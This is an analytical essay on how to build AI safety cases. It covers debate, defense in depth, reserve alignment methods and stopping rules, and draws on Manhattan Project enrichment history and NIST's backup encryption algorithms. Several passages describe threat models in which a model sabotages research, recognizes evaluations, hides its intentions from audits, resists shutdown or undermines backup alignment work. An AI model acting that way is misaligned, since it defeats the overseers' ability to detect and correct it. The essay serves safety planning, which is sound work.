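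In 2024, Anthropic sketched separate safety cases based on interpretability, on controlling an untrusted model, and on the incentives that training creates. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) showed the kind of evidence and argument it expected to need for more capable models. It found general points about the model reassuring but not sufficient, so it also examined the most important ways the model could commit sabotage. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic says both agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

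Anthropic made four general claims about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in 2026. The table compares three of them, as described in METR (2026) and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, with the claims in the debate sketch.

| Case | Claim | What supports it | One method or several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | The debaters are near equilibrium | Proofs, training results, and a guarantee that nobody has yet | One, debate |
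| Buhl and colleagues | Answers near equilibrium are mostly right | A proof about the debate rules and trials with human judges | One, debate |
| Buhl and colleagues | Errors stay rare in use | Continued debate training | One, debate |
| Buhl and colleagues | A few errors do little harm | Sealed data center, regular resets, narrow tasks | Several limits on the agent, plus debate |
| Anthropic | The model is unlikely to have dangerous goals | Earlier models, training incentives, the difficulty of creating such a model in research | Several |
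| Anthropic | An assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of use, outside tests | Several |
| Anthropic | The model couldn't have undermined the assessment | The model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and evidence on whether it recognizes tests | Several |

The four kinds of evidence in Anthropic's assessment aren't independent, because most of them rely on the assumption stated in the last claim. A model that recognized the simulated scenarios might well recognize the outside tests too. Interpretability and monitoring of ordinary use would be less affected, though a model could behave well in ordinary use while waiting for a better opportunity. Anthropic is right to make this assumption a separate claim, because reviewers can then examine it. But reviewers shouldn't multiply the probabilities that each kind of evidence is misleading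 as if those probabilities were independent.

Several kinds of evidence about one danger also don't make up for overlooking another, so a developer needs a good argument for every pathway to catastrophe. Anthropic considered at least eight pathways to sabotage in its February 2026 Risk Report, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. If eight pathways each carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total could be as high as 8 percent.

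### One strong argument or several weaker ones

Oscar Delaney, who has raised objections to defense in depth, would rather have one very strong, fairly simple argument for superintelligence, with every step easy to check, than many independent arguments that are vaguer and weaker. But Delaney admits that such arguments are hard to find, and that even an argument that the risk is very low may contain an unforeseen mistake in method.

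The chance that a safety argument is flawed can add far more risk than the argument itself estimates. Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 2 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.2 percent, two thousand times the argument's estimate. Lowering that estimate further would barely change the overall risk, but lowering the 2 percent chance of a flaw would reduce it.

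Two weaker arguments could help as much as this strong one, but only if they are independent. If each has a 15 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is about 2 percent. If 5 points of that 15 come from a shared assumption, the figure rises to about 6 percent, and the single strong argument is clearly better. Shared assumptions are also hard to find in vague arguments, which may leave them unstated. Delaney's preference therefore makes sense when reviewers can check the strong argument thoroughly, but less sense for an argument like the debate sketch, where they could check every step of a proof and still not know whether its assumptions hold for a real model.

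The bumpers plan largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments, and Anthropic's essay on the plan defends this as the practical choice. It argues that, for any level of confidence developers are likely to reach soon, building and testing bumpers is an easier way to get there than developing a deeper science of alignment. The essay deliberately leaves open how much confidence developers should have before they use a system. If a regulator demanded 99.9 percent confidence, bumpers might be the best available plan and still fall far short.

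Another difference is that the essay is about AI near human level, where developers may be able to correct a mistake, while Delaney's preference is specifically about a safety case for superintelligence. A developer could accept several imperfect legs in a case for near-human-level AI and still insist on something much stronger for superintelligence.

### When one agenda is discredited

A safety case that relies on one method fails as soon as someone discredits that method. If researchers showed that debaters regularly win with obfuscated arguments, the second claim in the debate sketch would be false, and good evidence for the other three wouldn't be enough to support the case. The developers would have to stop using the agent, restrict it severely, or switch to a reserve method that already had its own safety case. This would be disruptive, but it would be clear that the original case had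 failed.

A stack of defenses can lose a layer and still provide some protection. If three layers each miss 30 percent of dangerous cases independently, discrediting one raises the estimated joint miss rate from 2.7 to 9 percent, and the developers can decide whether that is acceptable. But this calculation assumes that the evidence against one layer gives no reason to doubt the other two.

The same problem affects legs. In the earlier example, each leg had a 0.10 chance of being unsound, and both were unsound with a probability of about 0.053. Once people learn that the first leg is unsound, the chance that the second is too becomes

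$$\frac{0.053}{0.10} \approx 0.53$$

If the first leg failed, a developer who dropped it and kept the earlier 10 percent doubt about the second would be far too confident. If the developer then finds that the shared assumption is true and the first leg failed for a separate reason, the doubt about the second falls to about 5 percent. If the shared assumption is false, the second leg is unsound too. The developer therefore needs to know why the first leg failed before relying on the second.

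Suppose researchers discredit probes because some kinds of deception have no stable pattern in a model's activations. This would be bad for interpretability but would hardly affect behavioral tests. If the reason is instead that models hide their intentions whenever they suspect an audit, behavioral tests become less reliable too. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue more broadly that when people find one set of assumptions was false, they may have to conclude that they don't understand the system well in general.

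The evidence for one leg can also refute another. If a proof is meant to show that software has no faults of a certain kind, a single test failure caused by such a fault refutes it. Only the testing leg then remains, though it may still be strong enough. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that one failure and 6,635 successes still give 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

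Anthropic's 2026 reports show how a safety case built on several arguments can change after bad news. In August, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, but wasn't broadly slowing its development work.

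A small change in the rating may have been the right response to that evidence. But developers can respond this way to one piece of bad news after another, because some other support for the safety case always seems to remain. A stopping rule for each claim would guard against this. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop relying on its alignment assessment if a deliberately misaligned model got past all four kinds of evidence.

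## How have large projects combined competition with retained alternatives?

A developer who promises to stop relying on a method needs an alternative. Two large projects handled this problem differently. The American atomic bomb project began with rival methods and ended up using several of them as stages of one process. The US standards institute NIST held a competition for new encryption methods, picked a winner, and then chose a second method as a backup.

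### Five ways to make bomb material

The designers of a uranium bomb needed uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in mass.

In 1942, Americans were working on four ways to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In gaseous diffusion, the lighter molecules of a uranium gas pass slightly more easily through a barrier full of microscopic holes. A centrifuge spins the gas, and thermal diffusion puts a uranium liquid between a hot wall and a cold one. A fifth method avoided separation by using a nuclear reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb.

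According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, the project's scientific leaders met on May 23, 1942 to compare the four approaches other than thermal diffusion, which only the Navy was developing. They saw no clear front-runner, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. Scherer reports that planners expected each approach to cost about $100 million. According to the Nuclear Museum, people soon called the contest a "horse race", and the program chiefs guessed that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, a year before the first one was.

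The centrifuge was dropped in November because its parts kept failing from vibration, and the other three methods went straight to full-scale plants. The committee had considered relying on electromagnetic separation alone, until its chairman persuaded the other members not to.

The experts' rankings were unstable. In mid-November, they ranked gaseous diffusion last of the three remaining methods. Within a month, a review committee had moved it to first place and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce a militarily useful amount of enriched uranium. But the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge was dropped because nobody could make it work soon enough, though Scherer notes that it later became the preferred method of low-income nations.

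### From rivals to a chain

The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was supposed to produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. But nobody could make a good enough barrier, so in late summer 1943 the project lowered K-25's target to about 50 percent uranium-235. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, would finish the enrichment. In December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, had to shut down Y-12's first unit because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted out the magnets.

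These problems led the project to reconsider thermal diffusion. A review in early 1943 had estimated that a plant doing all the enrichment this way would need about 21,800 columns and couldn't produce anything before 1946. In April 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory, suggested using the method only for a small first step. Groves ordered S-50, a plant with 2,142 columns that ran on steam from K-25's power station.

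S-50 delivered its first uranium to Y-12 by the end of October 1944, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. By April 1945, K-25 was producing richer uranium than S-50, so S-50's output went to K-25 first. The table combines enrichment levels from the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* with costs from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Plant | Method | Uranium-235 in its product | Cost through 1945 |
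|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | Up to 0.9% | $15.7 million |
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | 1.1%, later 7%, then 23% | $512 million |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | Up to 90% | $478 million |

Together, the three plants cost just over $1 billion of the project's $1.89 billion total. The National Park Service describes them as designed to operate simultaneously, but in Gosling's account the chain was largely improvised. K-25's early output was so weak that engineers had to redesign tanks, doors and liners at Y-12 to process it.

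Enrichment plants can work in a chain because each takes in uranium and puts out uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so the next plant can start where the last one stopped. If $x$ is the share of uranium-235, the ratio of uranium-235 to everything else is

$$R = \frac{x}{1-x}$$

Going from 0.7 to 90 percent multiplies this ratio by about 1,280. With K-25 at its best wartime level, the three plants multiplied it by

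$$1.29 \times 32.9 \times 30.1 \approx 1{,}280$$

S-50 did a tiny share of the enrichment work, but it provided richer feed for every later stage. If a plant processes the same amount of uranium and recovers the same fraction of the uranium-235, its output rises by 29 percent when the feed is 0.9 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.7 percent. S-50 started late, and by one estimate it made the Hiroshima bomb's uranium available only about a week sooner. But the whole project was spending around $100 million a month by mid-1944, so even a week of the project cost more than S-50 did.

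The plants were still not redundant, since neither Y-12 nor S-50 could replace the other. Y-12 was close to necessary, because without it S-50 and K-25 would have produced uranium enriched to 23 percent at most, far below what Y-12 was supplying for the bomb. S-50 was only useful, since losing it would have delayed the project somewhat.

The project did have redundancy between uranium and plutonium, since either could supply a bomb without the other. Suppose a uranium chain needs three plants, each with an independent 0.8 chance of working, and a separate plutonium route has a 0.4 chance. The chain works with a probability of 0.512, and the chance that at least one route works is

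$$1 - (1-0.512)(1-0.4) \approx 0.71$$

The plutonium route nearly failed. In July 1944, the laboratory gave up on firing one piece of plutonium into another, because reactor-made plutonium contained an isotope that would set off the reaction too early. The designers switched to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Implosion had been a low priority at first, but some work on it had continued.

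The chemists who extracted the plutonium also ended up using a method that had first lost out to another. They developed four extraction methods, and in 1943 the contractor DuPont chose bismuth phosphate over lanthanum fluoride, although the lead chemist could find little to distinguish them. A pilot plant then showed that bismuth phosphate was unsuitable for one later step and that lanthanum fluoride worked well there. The full-scale plant used both, followed by a third method for the final purification.

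### A backup chosen for being different

A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects internet traffic, so NIST has been running a project since 2016 to find replacements. In 2024, it published a standard based on ML-KEM, an algorithm that two parties can use to set up a secret key over a public network. It later selected HQC as a backup (NIST, 2025).

ML-KEM relies on the mathematics of structured lattices, while HQC relies on error-correcting codes. HQC needs more computing than ML-KEM, which NIST still tells organizations to adopt. NIST wanted HQC as a backup because a mathematical discovery that breaks ML-KEM might leave HQC intact. NIST also chose a backup for digital signatures, Sphincs+, which SecurityWeek describes as larger and slower than the alternatives but useful because it uses different mathematics.

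HQC is a reserve for ML-KEM rather than an added layer, although NIST calls it a "second line of defense". It protects nothing while only ML-KEM is in use. If someone breaks ML-KEM, they can read the messages it protected, including any they recorded years earlier, and switching to HQC would protect only later messages. To layer the two algorithms, engineers would have to combine them so that an attacker had to break both, and every connection would then have to run both.

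NIST is still working on HQC, with a draft standard, a public comment period, and a final version planned for 2027. The losing bets were the other three candidates from HQC's round, which won't become standards.

How much a reserve method helps depends mainly on how quickly people can switch to it. Suppose the main method has a 10 percent chance of breaking at some random point in the next ten years, and a second method has an 80 percent chance of still working if that happens. If neither method works after that, the system stays exposed for the rest of the ten years.

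| Arrangement | Average time exposed |
|---|---|
| Main method only | 6 months |
| Reserve that takes a year to put into use | 2.1 months |
| Reserve that takes a month to put into use | 1.3 months |
| Both methods in use from the start, as layers | 1.2 months |

On average, a reserve that people can switch to within a month, including the time it takes to notice the break, is nearly as good as a layer here, and nobody has to run it every day. SecurityWeek reports that NIST urges organizations to build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly. For some systems, though, a single month without protection could be disastrous.

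The bomb project's most useful fallback, thermal diffusion, survived by accident. The project's advisers had passed over the method in 1940 and again in 1942. President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the project, but the Navy kept paying for the research because it wanted nuclear power for submarines. Groves wasn't up to date on this work when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. If one organization had controlled all uranium research, it might well have shut thermal diffusion down.

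### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Engineers could measure the uranium at every stage. A sample with 12 percent uranium-235 was better than one with 7 percent, and the next plant could rely on that number. Alignment has no equivalent measurement. If an audit finds fewer warning signs after a round of training, the model may have improved, or it may be hiding them better. A model could therefore look better after each method in a chain without becoming any safer.

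Uranium enrichment in the bomb project also involved one quantity, and a later plant normally added to what an earlier one had achieved. An AI model has many properties that matter for safety, and training that improves one can damage another. If a developer trains a model to be honest and then trains it on long business tasks, the second stage may make it less honest without anyone noticing.

Encryption is a better comparison in this respect, because no instrument can measure how secure ML-KEM is. Cryptographers trust an algorithm after many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Researchers could attack alignment methods in the same way. But others can check a published attack on an encryption algorithm, while people may disagree for years about whether an alignment method has failed, or may not notice the failure.

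The bigger difference is that uranium has no goals, so it poses no risk of deceptive alignment or collusion, which Dung and Mai list as failure modes. Encryption algorithms such as ML-KEM do have intelligent opponents, but those opponents are outside the algorithm. A misaligned AI system, by contrast, may itself look for ways around its safeguards.

Cryptographers can develop HQC as a backup without any risk that ML-KEM will interfere with the work. If alignment researchers use their main AI system to develop a reserve method, however, that system could sabotage it, and both methods could then fail from the same cause. To avoid this, the researchers would need to do the most sensitive work themselves or use an older, weaker model that they have better reason to trust.

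Mistakes may also be harder to correct in alignment. Groves skipped the pilot plants to save time, which caused months of breakdowns. But a broken enrichment plant mostly produced too little uranium, so engineers could repair it and try again. Geoffrey Irving argues that developers may not get a second try with a superintelligent model.

### One joint AGI project

If several governments and AI companies agreed to stop competing and build AGI in a single project, they could start by testing several training designs on small models, much as the atomic bomb project tested several methods of enriching uranium. They would eventually have to choose one design for the main system, because some designs are incompatible. The early rankings of the uranium methods suggest that they shouldn't rely on one committee's opinion if they can run another round of tests.

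After choosing a main design, the project could look for smaller jobs that the losing methods do well, as the plutonium chemists did. It should also keep at least one complete alternative in reserve, chosen because it relies on different assumptions, even if it performs worse. For example, if AI systems started to resist being shut down, the project could switch to POST agents, a design that Dung and Mai suggest keeping ready for that case. The project should agree on a stopping rule for the main design before spending enormous sums on it.

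A joint project might also be able to use methods that companies avoid. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to adopt Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because both have a high safety tax and the companies might fall behind. They suggest that well-funded public projects could be better placed to pursue these methods. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two, because it doesn't depend on people labeling data and has no obvious limit on its performance.

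Public money alone doesn't remove the pressure, though. The Manhattan Project had government funding and almost no budget limit, but it still took large risks to save time because its leaders feared that Germany was ahead. According to Gosling, Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. If the leaders of a national AGI project believed they were in a race, they could be as unwilling to accept a safety tax as any company. Dung and Mai's argument is strongest for a project with no serious rivals and some way to verify that.

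A single project also risks having everyone work on the same approach. Separate companies and nonprofits sometimes keep an unpopular idea alive, as the Navy did, and merging them would remove that protection. Resolution's structure might help. A handful of research directors have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas, while the areas share security, funding and tools for automated research. The founders want to keep the strengths of small teams, such as focus and strong opinions, and still have people from different areas talk often. They argue that if superintelligence is a few years away and separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months, they will have very few exchanges before it arrives.

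This is still a plan, with a modest target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. All the directors report to Geoffrey Irving, so they keep their autonomy only as long as the leadership allows it. Resolution hopes to prevent uniformity by making a portfolio of bets part of its culture from the start and by supporting independent organizations. A joint AGI project would be under much more pressure, so culture might not be enough. The project could give each research director a budget fixed for several years and leave at least one reserve method to an outside organization that it can't close.

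Autonomy also has a drawback, because directors tend to believe in their own methods. Ernest Lawrence, who led the work on electromagnetic separation, repeatedly lobbied Groves to expand Y-12. He was right that the plant was essential, but an equally enthusiastic director could be wrong. A joint project would therefore need people outside the divisions to compare the results, although the bomb project's outside reviewers misjudged Lawrence's method.

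### What retained alternatives cost

Every alternative needs its own experts, who may be harder to find than money. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how fast new alignment organizations can start, and admits that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. If a joint project puts ten senior people on a reserve method, it can't replace them on the main one simply by raising salaries. It might do better with one well-staffed reserve than with four that each depend on a single person.

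Methods that run together also need people to coordinate them. Groves's deputy had to work out a complicated schedule for moving uranium between three enrichment plants whose output kept changing. If every pair of methods needs testing for interference, three methods need three tests and six need 15, and the project has to repeat them whenever the model changes. A reserve method avoids most of this work while it isn't in use, but someone still has to show that it could take over.

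Reserves also look wasteful until someone needs them. DuPont built the first large plutonium reactor with many more fuel tubes than the plan required, and some scientists complained that the company was too cautious. When the reactor started up in September 1944, its power began to fall after about three hours, and by the next evening it had shut down. The reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain it. Engineers could overcome this only by loading more uranium into the extra tubes.

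Empty tubes stay useful for years, but an alignment method may not. Its experts leave, its software stops working with new systems, and nobody knows whether it would work on the latest model. In the ten-year example, the reserve had an 80 percent chance of working when needed. If each new generation of AI models that nobody tests it on cuts that chance by a fifth, then after five generations it is

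$$0.8 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.26$$

If switching takes a year, the average exposure would then be 4.7 months, not much better than the 6 months with no reserve.

The project could slow this decay with regular drills. For each new generation, the reserve team could use its own method to train a small version of the current model, run the usual audits on it, and record how long everything took. If a drill fails, the project can repair or replace the reserve while the main method is still working.
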